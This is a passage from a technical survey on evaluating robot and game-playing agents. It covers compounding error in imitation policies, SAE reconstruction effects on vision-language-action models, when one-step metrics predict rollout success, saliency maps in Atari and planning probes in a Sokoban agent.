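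Whether a deviation appears to grow depends heavily on how many steps are measured. Goyal started from demonstration states on a simple lifting task and found that the deviation was clearly growing for 69.7% of them when measured over 8 steps, but for only 21.1% over 24 steps. Deviations tended to rise quickly and then level off, so a shorter measurement would have overestimated the long-term growth.

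In the other version, the policy chose a new action at every step and could react to the error. This often stopped the deviation from growing but rarely shrank it. Each task had only 3 to 88 states from which the deviation clearly shrank, compared with hundreds from which it did not.

In the table's terms, *a* is usually close to 1, so a single push neither fades nor explodes. But an activation edit can push at every step. If the pushes all go in the same direction, they could add up as in the middle row, and a small bias might eventually make the agent fail the task. Goyal disturbed only one action per run, so these measurements don't show whether that happens.

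Reduced compounding error is also a common explanation for why chunking works, since a policy that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to go wrong. Lazzati and colleagues tested this with *delayed policies*, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. On 90 LIBERO tasks, ordinary one-action policies succeeded 68.9% of the time, chunked policies 89.2% and delayed policies 94.0%. The delayed policies made as many decisions as the ordinary ones, so making fewer decisions can't be the main reason for the improvement.

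They propose two other reasons. First, an older observation contains less accumulated error, and they prove that delay lowers worst-case growth as much as chunking does. Second, human demonstrators pause, such as before pulling a drawer handle, and a policy that receives only the current image has no information about how long it has already waited. On the harder task of hanging up a tool, delayed policies reached only 51.6%, while chunked ones reached 75.2% and ordinary ones 28.0%, so chunking must have some further benefit.

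Park and Levine separated these causes with scripted demonstrations that imitate human habits. One-action policies failed almost completely on two tasks even with unlimited fresh data, which rules out a shortage of data. Policies with random delays did much better, so Park and Levine conclude that compounding error alone may not explain the failures. This inference is weak, because Lazzati and colleagues proved that a delayed policy also compounds less error. In a more convincing test, Park and Levine made the script draw a new plan at every step, so that its actions no longer depended on the past. The gap between one-action and chunked policies narrowed but did not close, which suggests that both causes matter.

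An edit could therefore lower the success rate by disrupting the policy's timing. If the edit removes information about how long the arm has waited at the handle, the arm may pull too early. This failure could easily look like a general loss of precision.

### Recovery in language agents

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared a small language model before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with many turns. The trained model completed more tasks. To test whether it also chose better actions, the researchers gave both versions the same intermediate states, drawn equally from each version's runs, and scored 16 actions from each version.

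| | Coding task | Grid navigation task |
|---|---|---|
| States where the trained model's actions were better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, right after an inserted mistake | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Success when continuing after the mistake, original model | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Success when continuing after the mistake, trained model | 38.5% | 51.3% |

On ordinary states, the trained model's actions were no better on average than the other model's. Its advantage appeared after mistakes and late in an episode, and it shrank or reversed when the agent had few turns. A researcher who compared the two models only on ordinary states would have concluded that training had not helped.

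An intervention's effect also depends on the environment. Rakhsha and colleagues replaced an agent's history with a short, correct summary at every turn and let the run continue. This helped in ListWorld but lowered success in a grid-navigation game. At comparable levels of difficulty, the summaries helped the two smaller Qwen3 models and hurt the two larger ones.

### Reading a null result or a large effect

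If an ablation leaves the success rate unchanged, the policy may not use the feature, or feedback may have corrected the effect. To tell these apart, a researcher can take states from the ablated rollouts and compare the policy's actions with and without the ablation. If the actions differ, the ablation has an effect that the success rate doesn't capture. A tighter tolerance or a shorter time limit may reveal this effect by leaving less room for recovery. If the policy might use the feature to recover from errors, the researcher should also disturb the arm in runs with and without the ablation, because an ordinary episode may never require the feature.

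A large drop is ambiguous too, since a slight but constant disturbance can add up to a failure. An SAE reconstruction with a small error could break a policy this way. A norm-matched random control helps, but two activation edits of the same size can move the hand by different amounts, so it also helps to check how much each edit changes the first action, before any feedback.

The hybrid runs from the lemma can help locate the damage. A researcher can apply the edit for the first *t* steps, switch it off, and plot the success rate against *t*. A steady decline from the beginning would suggest accumulated drift, while a sudden drop around the grasp would suggest that the edit interferes with grasping. The same runs with a random edit would serve as a control.

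## When one-step measures predict behavior and when they fail

Rollouts are slow, and on a physical robot someone has to reset the scene after each one. Scoring a network on recordings is much faster, so it would help to know when those scores predict behavior in whole episodes. Several studies have measured both on the same networks.

### How well an SAE copies the activations

An SAE's reconstruction always differs a little from the original activations. Researchers usually report the *fraction of variance explained*,

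$$1-\frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i-\hat h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $h_i$ is an original activation vector, $\hat h_i$ is its reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average over all inputs. A perfect copy scores 100%, and writing in the average every time scores 0%.

Jin and colleagues tested whether a high score is enough. They replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction at every step, without changing any features, and ran ten rollouts on each LIBERO task.

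| Policy and layer | Variance explained | Success with the reconstruction | Ordinary success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 0.0% | 68.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 68.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 68.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 34.8% | 68.0% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 96.3–99.6% | 95.8–97.8% | 96.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 95.9–99.7% | 95.8–97.2% | 96.4% |

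Explained variance doesn't even rank the layers correctly by success rate. π0.5 succeeded 97.2% of the time with the least accurate reconstruction in its action expert, while OpenVLA never succeeded with one that explained 99.9% of the variance. An unlucky training run is unlikely to explain this mismatch. Three SAEs trained from different random seeds explained almost the same variance at OpenVLA's layer 31, and the policy succeeded in about 32% of runs with them, compared with 76% without an SAE.

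Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two policies output actions. A small error in the activations can move one of OpenVLA's seven action tokens into another of its 256 bins. The policy picks the tokens in sequence, so one wrong choice can also affect the next. In the failed rollouts, the arm typically almost stopped moving and stayed that way. A motionless arm leaves the camera image unchanged, so the policy receives the same input, the SAE makes the same error, and the policy chooses another near-zero action. This stall can't happen in a recording, because the images keep changing whatever the policy outputs. π0.5 outputs continuous numbers, so a small error changes its motion only slightly.

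Grant and colleagues found the same thing in OpenVLA, which failed every task with an SAE at any layer but the last. OpenVLA-OFT has the same 7-billion-parameter backbone but outputs continuous values. They report that its success with an SAE was as high as 99.2% and averaged 80.1% over all 32 layers, compared with 95.4% without one. This fits the explanation, but the bins aren't the only difference between the models, because OpenVLA-OFT also outputs eight actions at once.

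For any policy, the score weights each direction in the activations by how much the activations vary along it, regardless of how much the policy depends on it. An SAE could lose a direction that accounts for 0.1% of the variance and still score 99.9%, even if the policy uses that direction to decide when to close the gripper. Jin and colleagues found some evidence of such a loss in OpenVLA. On LIBERO-Spatial, a simple classifier given the raw activations, averaged over a rollout, told successful episodes from failed ones with 97.6% accuracy (counting both groups equally). With the SAE's features, its accuracy was 79.4%.

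### Averaging over action positions

π0.5's action expert has a separate set of activations for each of the 50 actions in a chunk. An SAE can reconstruct the 50 sets one by one, or it can reconstruct their average and write the result into all 50 positions. Grant and colleagues tried both. The averaging SAEs explained more than 95% of the variance, yet success across the four LIBERO suites fell from 89.9% to 3.3%.

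Those SAEs learn to copy the average, and even a perfect copy of the average contains nothing about how the first action should differ from the fiftieth. Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 loses the distinction between approaching an object, handling it and finishing. Other policies reacted very differently:

| Policy | Ordinary success | Positions reconstructed separately | Positions averaged | Error of the separate reconstruction |
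|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% | 0.018 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% | 0.072 |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% | 0.008 |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 0.002 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% | 0.010 |

The last column is the squared error as a share of the variance. X-VLA has less than half of π0.5's error, but its success falls far more. Grant and colleagues think X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 have nearly the same activations at every position. That would explain why averaging harms them little, but not why X-VLA does so much better with averaging than without it.

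They also trained SAEs with an extra penalty that pushes features at neighbouring time steps to be similar. For GR00T N1.5, this lowered reconstruction error from 0.010 to 0.008, but the success rate fell from 80.0% to 76.2%. Someone choosing between the two SAEs by reconstruction error would have picked the one with the lower success rate.

Success also depends on how the researcher writes the SAE's output back into the model. Grant and colleagues repeated the averaging test on three models but added the SAE's output as a change to the original activations instead of overwriting them. Success rose from 0.0% to 73.3% on OpenVLA-OFT, from 2.0% to 82.0% on GR00T N1.5 and from 3.3% to 100.0% on X-VLA. They didn't try this on π0.5. Each figure comes from a single test condition, and for GR00T N1.5 and X-VLA, overwriting did far more damage in that condition than it did on average. The recovery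 also doesn't show that the SAE captured what the policy needs, because the original activations can still supply it.

The damage depends partly on the SAE's settings. When Grant and colleagues let π0.5's SAEs use 128 features at a time instead of 32, success with separate reconstruction rose from 45% to 85%, about the same as with no SAE. With 64 features, they measured a loss of almost nine percentage points on π0.5, while Jin and colleagues, also with 64, measured almost none. The two groups trained their SAEs differently and tested different layers, so a result for one SAE may not hold for another, even on the same policy.

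A reconstruction that preserves task success can still lose the information a researcher wants to study. Grant and colleagues replaced X-VLA's instruction with filler words, then added back the activation difference that the true instruction makes in the language pathway. The policy completed the chosen task in 54 of 90 episodes when they did this through an SAE that treats positions separately, but in only 2 of 90 when they used an averaging SAE.

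### Corrections that fade

An edit's effect can also be exactly what the researcher wanted at the step where it acts and then fade. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in *world models*, networks that predict what an environment will look like after an action. A world model can predict many steps ahead by taking its own predictions as input, so its errors accumulate much as a policy's do.

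They used three models that carry information forward in different ways. DIAMOND generates each image from the previous four, DreamerV3 has a recurrent memory, and STORM uses a transformer that stores the history. Each model predicted three environments: the survival game Crafter, the platform game CoinRun, and Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole. The test went as follows:

1. Give the model real frames, then let it generate four predictions on its own.
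2. Edit its activations while it generates the next prediction.
3. Stop editing and let it generate eight more.
4. Repeat without the edit, using the same actions and the same random noise.
5. Score both runs against what really happened.

If $q(h)$ is the quality of the prediction *h* steps after the edit, on a scale from 0 to 100, the two outcomes are

$$\text{immediate gain}=\mathbb{E}\big[q_{\text{edit}}(0)-q_{\text{none}}(0)\big]$$

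$$\text{sustained gain}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{8}\sum_{h=1}^{8}\big(q_{\text{edit}}(h)-q_{\text{none}}(h)\big)\Big]$$

The second formula assumes that all eight later frames can be scored; otherwise the average covers only those that can.

To find out how much an edit could achieve, Yao and colleagues first patched in the activations that the model computes from the real observation. This is impossible in practice because it requires the observation the model is meant to predict. In one CoinRun example with STORM, the patch raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy had fallen to 70.0%, compared with 61.3% in the unedited run. Scoring only the edited frame would have greatly overestimated the lasting benefit.

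They then tested ten editors trained to predict the correction without the real observation. The table gives gains in percentage points.

| World model | Environment | Immediate gain, real activations | Sustained gain, real activations | Sustained gain, best learned editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 0.31 |
| DIAMOND | Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 0.32 |
| DIAMOND | CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 2.25 |
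| DreamerV3 | Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| DreamerV3 | Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 3.22 |
| DreamerV3 | CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| STORM | Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 2.06 |
| STORM | Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 0.66 |
| STORM | CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 0.44 |

With the real activations, the sustained gain was smaller than the immediate gain in six of the nine cases and larger in three, so assuming a fixed rate of decay would not predict the sustained gain from the immediate one. The immediate gain also doesn't reliably identify the best learned editor, since the editor with the largest immediate gain did not have the largest sustained gain in four of the nine cases. Many of these gains are too small to distinguish from zero, so some of the changes in ranking are probably noise.

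Whether an effect lasts depends on whether the model carries the edited values forward, which a single forward pass cannot show. Yao and colleagues restored one part of the model's state to its unedited value one step after the edit, then checked how much of the effect survived. In DIAMOND, most of it disappeared when they restored the newest image. In DreamerV3, it disappeared when they restored the recurrent memory but largely survived when they restored the sampled prediction. In STORM, both the latest prediction and the stored history carried the effect.

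They also retrained one editor, LoReFT, to reduce the error over the four predictions after the edit instead of at the edited step. On Cartpole with STORM, this made the edited prediction worse, lowering the immediate gain from 0.82 to −1.21, but raised the sustained gain slightly, from 0.59 to 0.75. On Cartpole with DIAMOND, the sustained gain rose from 0.32 to 3.24. Retraining improved the sustained gain in five of the nine cases, but on CoinRun with DIAMOND it made both gains negative.

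These rollouts are simpler than an agent's because the actions were fixed in advance. A policy acting on the corrected predictions would choose different actions, which could preserve the correction or undo it sooner.

### Action error and success on a real arm

The most common one-step measure in robot learning compares the policy's actions with a human's on demonstrations held back from training. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared this measure with the results of 930 rollouts of a low-cost arm picking up a green ball and dropping it in a basket. The study covers ACT, SmolVLA, π0.5 with only its action expert trained, and Diffusion Policy, which turns random noise into actions step by step. Cowling trained each policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations and scored 82 trained versions on 25 other demonstrations.

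The table uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 if lower error always goes with higher success and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. "Trimmed" means Cowling cut the idle moments before the demonstrator first moved.

| Policy | Correlation of error with success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Among versions with equally many demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
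| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

In the first column, lower error goes with higher success, at least for ACT. Differences in the number of demonstrations would alone produce correlations about as strong, because more demonstrations both lower the error and raise success. Among versions trained on the same demonstrations, the error had no detectable relation to success.

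Across policies with 200 demonstrations, lower error went with lower success (the correlation between error and success was +0.90 over five model lines). Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. Part of this pattern comes from the scoring, since Cowling measured ACT's error over 100 future actions and Diffusion Policy's over only 24, and errors grow for actions further in the future.

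The larger problem was that the arm never left its starting position in 96% of rollouts with untrimmed Diffusion Policy and 47% with SmolVLA. The held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the human always started moving eventually. During the idle frames before that, staying still is the correct action, so a policy that never moves could score well on them. Trimming those frames from the training data raised success from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70, while the error on held-out data looked slightly worse.

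The error predicted success much better in rollouts where the arm moved. For SmolVLA, its correlation with success in those rollouts was −0.81. Cowling scored SmolVLA and π0.5 over the same 50 actions. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were nearly equal (4.98 and 5.11), and they succeeded in 71% and 73% of the rollouts where the arm moved. Over all rollouts, SmolVLA succeeded in 38% and π0.5 in 73%.

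Action error is at least a better measure than the training loss. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn by removing artificial noise from demonstrated actions, and their loss measures how well they do this, averaged over all noise levels. During training, this loss rose two- to fivefold on held-out data, while the error of the fully denoised actions stayed level or fell by up to 29%.

### Why fifty similar policies gave a cleaner result

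Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *WorldToken*. They trained 50 policies on 23 simulated kitchen tasks, using five model sizes, five amounts of data and two random seeds. Their published figures give a rank correlation of −0.98 between action error on held-out demonstrations and success in rollouts.

Several differences could explain this. All 50 policies share one design, which compresses each observation into a single token, and the error covers the same number of future actions for each policy. Their success rates also range from 14.1% to 61.2%, and policies that differ this much are easier to rank. Yang and colleagues ran about 350,000 episodes, or some 7,000 per policy, while Cowling had about 11 per trained version. With so few episodes, a true success rate of 50% can easily come out as 35% or 65%, so Cowling could have missed a modest relation among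 similar versions.

Much of the −0.98 correlation also comes from differences in the amount of training data, as it did on the real arm. Among the ten policies trained on any one amount, the correlation ranges from about −0.4 to −0.95. It is weakest with the most data, where the 649-million-parameter policies had an error of 0.084 and succeeded 58.3% of the time, while the 85-million-parameter policies had a higher error, 0.091, but succeeded 59.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues note that larger models get better at matching the demonstrated actions without completing correspondingly more tasks. They suggest that the data may contain too little variety, since the simulator generates trajectories by transforming a fixed set of human demonstrations.

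Action error can show that a policy trained on 1,000 demonstrations per task will beat one trained on 100. It's much less useful for choosing between two good policies, which is usually the harder decision.

### When apparent robustness is a bad sign

A one-step measure can also be accurate and still lead to the wrong conclusion. In *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, Malili (2026) trained policies on two simulated tasks while adding random noise to the reported position of the object. Malili then shifted that reported position by a few millimetres in recorded states and measured how much the action changed. The ratio α is this change divided by the change for a policy trained on exact positions. An α of 0.25 means a 10 mm shift in the reported position changes the action as much as a 2.5 mm shift would for the policy trained on exact positions.

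Noise-trained policies had a low α because they had a second source of information. A human demonstrator steers towards the object, so in the recordings the position of the robot's own hand indicates where the object is. If a policy's guess from the hand has error variance *V* and the reading has noise variance $s^2$, the best way to combine them gives the reading a weight of

$$\alpha=\frac{V}{V+s^2}$$

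In the can-pickup task, policies that generate actions by diffusion and were trained with 12 mm of noise had an α of about 0.25, which implies a *V* of 48 mm², or a typical error of 7 mm. The formula then gives an α of about 0.08 for 24 mm of noise. Malili estimated *V* at one noise level for each task and type of policy, and used these estimates to predict ten sensitivities at other levels, with an average error of 0.025.

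A policy with a low α can still be misled by a constant error in the reading during a rollout. The error hardly affects any single action, but the policy's actions move the hand. If the reading is off by 10 mm throughout the episode, the hand drifts towards the wrong place, and its position then seems consistent with the wrong reading. Until the gripper touches something, the policy receives exactly the inputs it would get if the object really were displaced by 10 mm. All 15 policies that passed Malili's checks followed a constant offset more than would be expected from α, and eight followed it fully.

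Policies with a lower α also succeeded less often, so choosing the policy that seemed most robust on recordings would have tended to select a worse one. Malili then used this pattern to predict the success of new diffusion policies at two other noise levels before running any of them. The predictions for the can task were within 3 percentage points of the actual success rates, with a margin of error of about 8 points. However, the amount of noise in training predicted success equally well, so measuring α added nothing there.

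### When a one-step measure can replace rollouts

Researchers can trust a one-step measure most when they have compared it with rollouts on the same kind of policy and it has then predicted new cases. For an SAE, "the same kind" means the same architecture, layer and way of writing the result back. Without that comparison, researchers can't know which values are good enough (99.9% was too low for one layer of OpenVLA) or, as with α, even whether higher or lower values are better.

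The recordings also need to contain the situations in which the policies differ. A small batch of rollouts can show whether they do. If most failures begin with an arm that doesn't move, a score on demonstrations is a poor predictor of success, but it may still predict fairly well what happens after the arm starts. The researcher could then use rollouts only to measure how often the arm starts. Differences between policies should also be large compared with the scatter in earlier comparisons.

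Cowling, Yang and colleagues, and Malili all compared trained policies without editing them, so their studies don't address the edits made in interpretability work. Because an edited policy is not the product of any training process, a correlation across trained policies is weak support for using action error to rank edits.

One-step measures are still useful for deciding which rollouts to run. Jin and colleagues scored every active SAE feature on recordings and ran their suppression experiments on only a few. To check the scores, a researcher should also run rollouts for some low-scoring features, because the scores could miss a feature that the policy uses only to recover from mistakes.

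## Game-playing agents: saliency maps in Atari and plans in Sokoban

Video games are convenient for testing claims about agents because episodes are easy to run and a researcher can move an object or add a wall and watch how the agent reacts. Many explanations of how Atari agents play, though, came from *saliency maps*, which are heat maps of the image regions that most affect a network's output at a single step. When researchers later changed the games to check such explanations, the maps proved unreliable. Work on the puzzle game Sokoban has produced much better evidence, because researchers edited the agent's internals and let it keep playing.

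### How perturbation saliency works

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, trained agents with a recurrent memory on several Atari games. At each step, such an agent outputs a score for every possible action and an estimate of future reward. *Perturbation saliency* measures how much these outputs change when a small part of the image becomes blurry:

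1. Take the current frame $I_t$ and make a blurred copy of it, $A(I_t)$.
2. Choose a location $(i,j)$ and build a mask *M* that is close to 1 there and fades to 0 around it.
3. Mix the two images, so that only the area around $(i,j)$ is blurry.
4. Give the network the mixed frame, leaving all earlier frames as they were.
5. Record how far the outputs move, and repeat for locations five pixels apart.

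In symbols, the mixed frame and the saliency of a location are

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j)=I_t\odot(1-M)+A(I_t)\odot M$$

$$S_\pi(t,i,j)=\tfrac12\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\rVert^2$$

where ⊙ multiplies images pixel by pixel, $\pi_u$ is the list of action scores, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the history with the mixed frame in last place. A blur removes information about where something is without adding a new object, as a grey square would. If the ball in Pong is blurry, the network has less precise information about its position.

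This is the size of a fixed-history effect. The formula squares the change, so a map shows that a region matters but not which action it makes more likely.

To test whether the maps can locate a region that matters, Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in three games. The brightness of these pixels showed an expert agent's most probable move. One group of agents learned to copy the expert with real hints, and a control group learned with random ones. All the agents reached at least human-level scores, and the researchers could not tell the groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly distinguished the groups in all three games. Among 31 students who compared videos of two Breakout agents, the share who correctly picked the control agent as more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they watched the same videos with saliency added.

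This is good evidence that the maps can find an influential region. But a hint pixel has only one possible use, which the researchers knew in advance. A ball or a gap in a wall could influence an agent in many ways, and the map looks much the same for all of them.

### Explanations drawn from the maps

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. From watching it play, Greydanus and colleagues thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But in the maps, little except the agent's own paddle was salient while the ball approached, and only the ball was salient after the winning shot. They concluded that the agent carried out a precise series of actions that worked because the game is deterministic, and that it had overfitted to this one opponent.

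The same maps have another possible explanation. The agent has a memory, and the method blurs only the newest frame. If the memory already holds the ball's position and speed, blurring the ball once would change little, even if the agent tracks the ball closely. Deflecting the ball mid-flight would distinguish the two explanations, because an agent repeating a fixed series of actions would miss it.

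In Breakout, strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces above it and scores quickly. Greydanus and colleagues found that the agent's estimate of future reward suddenly became sensitive to the far left of the wall and stayed that way until the tunnel was finished. They described this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode".

The maps were more useful for finding faults. In Ms. Pac-Man, a weak agent's output did not seem to depend on the ghosts. This led the researchers to look at the rewards, and they noticed that the agent received zero reward instead of a penalty when a ghost caught it.

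Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, checked how researchers used saliency maps. They searched 90 papers that cited one of four saliency methods and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. Forty of the claims offered explanations of the agent's behavior, beyond describing where it was focusing. Only three of the 46 came with any further experiment, and none of the eight claims from Greydanus and colleagues did. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

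The three exceptions show that a check can take little effort. In one, the researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized its route, so they put an extra pellet next to the route. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its actions from training. In another, they turned a formation of Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear it. In the third, visualizations of a submarine game suggested that the agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low, and full episodes confirmed that it mostly died of suffocation.

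### Moving the tunnel

Atrey and colleagues proposed writing every claim in a form that an experiment could contradict, namely that if certain objects are salient, then the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behavior. They tested three such claims using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher set the position of every object. Moving an object in Toybox produces a valid game screen, unlike blurring pixels, which produces images the game would never draw.

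The tests used agents without recurrent memory and three kinds of saliency map: perturbation saliency, *Jacobian saliency* and *object saliency*. Jacobian saliency uses the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, and object saliency covers a whole object with the background color.

The Breakout claim was that the agent recognizes a partly finished tunnel and steers the ball towards it. If so, the tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. The tunnel's saliency depended heavily on its location, which suggests that the agent has no general representation of tunnels.

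However, this test only compares saliency maps with each other. Atrey and colleagues did not measure whether the agent still sent the ball into the shifted tunnel, so the result weakens the evidence for the tunnel story but does not show that the story is false. Counting how often the ball enters a tunnel in each position, with an intact wall as a control, would test the behavior directly.

The second test did measure behavior. Amidar is a maze game similar to Pac-Man, and the score display was often as salient as the player's own character. Perhaps the agent used the score to keep track of where it was on its route. The researchers changed the displayed number in four ways while the agent played:

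- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it for the whole game.
- They made it count down from 3,000.

All four changes, each tested in 50 runs, lowered the reward by different amounts, and the agent often died early. The saliency of the score display was almost the same as in normal games. Across the three kinds of map, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from −0.10 to 0.29. The maps correctly showed that the score affects play, but they gave almost no indication of how much harm each change would do.

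The third test followed from Atrey and colleagues' observation that enemies in Amidar seemed more salient when they came close, as they would if the agent were watching for collisions. In perturbation maps from ordinary play, distance and saliency were weakly correlated, at −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction. With object saliency, they were even closer to zero. Distance itself therefore doesn't seem to make an enemy salient. Again, the researchers did not test whether the agent avoids enemies.

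They concluded that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. A map can suggest which object to move or hide next, but the explanation has to come from what the agent does after that change.

### The Pong shortcut

A later discovery about Pong shows that a sensible-looking map can be misleading. The built-in opponent always follows the ball up and down, so its paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. An agent could therefore use the opponent's paddle to position its own.

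Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found this shortcut by building an agent whose decisions a person can read. The agent first converts the screen into a list of objects with their positions and colors, then computes relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two paddles. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers then convert that network into a decision tree.

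The researchers then checked ordinary agents that learn from pixels. The importance maps for these agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for a competent player. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible while leaving it active, the agents failed even to catch the ball. The researchers could fix this problem in the readable agent by removing the distance to the opponent from its list of relations before training, which forced it to rely on the ball.

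A second variation, LazyEnemy, keeps the opponent visible but makes it stand still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of pixel-based agent on it. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and an agent that moves at random gets about −21. Four of the six scored between 18 and 20 in the normal game but between −15 and −18 in LazyEnemy. A fifth, C51, fell from 5 to −13.

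The sixth, IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6, which is within the margin of error. Two agents given object masks instead of raw pixels still scored 12. The shortcut is therefore common but not inevitable, and someone who tested only one type of agent could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the rest.

Even LazyEnemy doesn't fully establish that an agent uses the opponent's paddle to position its own. In training, the opponent never stood still as the ball approached, so the unfamiliar scene may have disrupted the network in some other way. A more direct test would place the opponent's paddle at the wrong height as the ball comes in. If the shortcut explanation is right, the agent's paddle should move to that height. There would be no reason to expect this movement from a general disruption.

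### Easier games, lower scores

LazyEnemy belongs to HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games. The games' source code is proprietary, so Blüml and colleagues create the variations by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs. They focus on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same, so that added difficulty can't explain a drop in an agent's performance.

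The table gives scores in the original game and then in the variation. DQN, PPO and IMPALA are reinforcement learning methods for training agents. Each of their scores is the average of the middle half of 30 episodes, ranked by score, which limits the influence of unusually good or bad episodes.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still as the ball approaches | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
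| Frostbite, ice floes aligned and motionless | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball colored red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |

The human scores come from 128 people who each played one of 15 games. On average, people improved in 13 of the games. IMPALA was the most robust of the pixel-based agents, but it lost more than half its score in 10 games. It did better in others. For example, stopping all the cars in Freeway, where the player must cross a road, raised IMPALA's score from 33 to 35 but lowered PPO's from 31 to 8.

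The comparison between people and agents isn't entirely fair. Participants practiced for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original game for 15 minutes and then played the variation for 15 minutes, so part of their improvement may come from practice. They could also learn while playing the variation, whereas the agents' weights were frozen. In Pong, people scored −12, only slightly better than the failing agents' −15 on LazyEnemy, but unlike the agents, they didn't get worse on the variation.

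The drops also have different causes. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to her joey, but she also earns points for punching monkeys. The agents had learned to fight rather than climb, so removing the monkeys removed their source of points. This shows that they had learned a different goal from the one the designers intended, not that they misread the screen. In Breakout, only the colors changed, so the network probably no longer recognized the paddle or ball. A low score doesn't distinguish a wrong goal from a failure of recognition, so a researcher has to watch the episodes or design a more specific test.

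### An agent that seems to plan

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Many researchers use the game to study planning because success depends on thinking ahead.

The DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) agent is a recurrent network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is *model-free*: it learns from reward which actions work and has no separate model of the game in which to try out moves. Yet it behaves as if it plans. It solves more levels if researchers force it to stand still for a few steps at the start, presumably because it has more time to compute. A complicated set of learned habits might produce the same behavior, so this doesn't settle whether the agent plans.

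Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied the internals of such an agent. They say an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. Their agent plays on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. It has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the agent updates all three layers three times, and each of these updates is called a *tick*.

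Bush and colleagues first tested whether the memory contains information about future moves. For each square, they defined two quantities: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. They trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes to predict these quantities from the 32 numbers for that square, then tested the probes on 1,000 other episodes.

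The probes did far better than control probes that received the board instead of the agent's memory, which suggests that they weren't just working out the answer from the layout. Adding the agent's memory for neighboring squares improved a probe very little, so the agent seems to store what will happen at each square in the matching place in its memory.

### Watching a plan form

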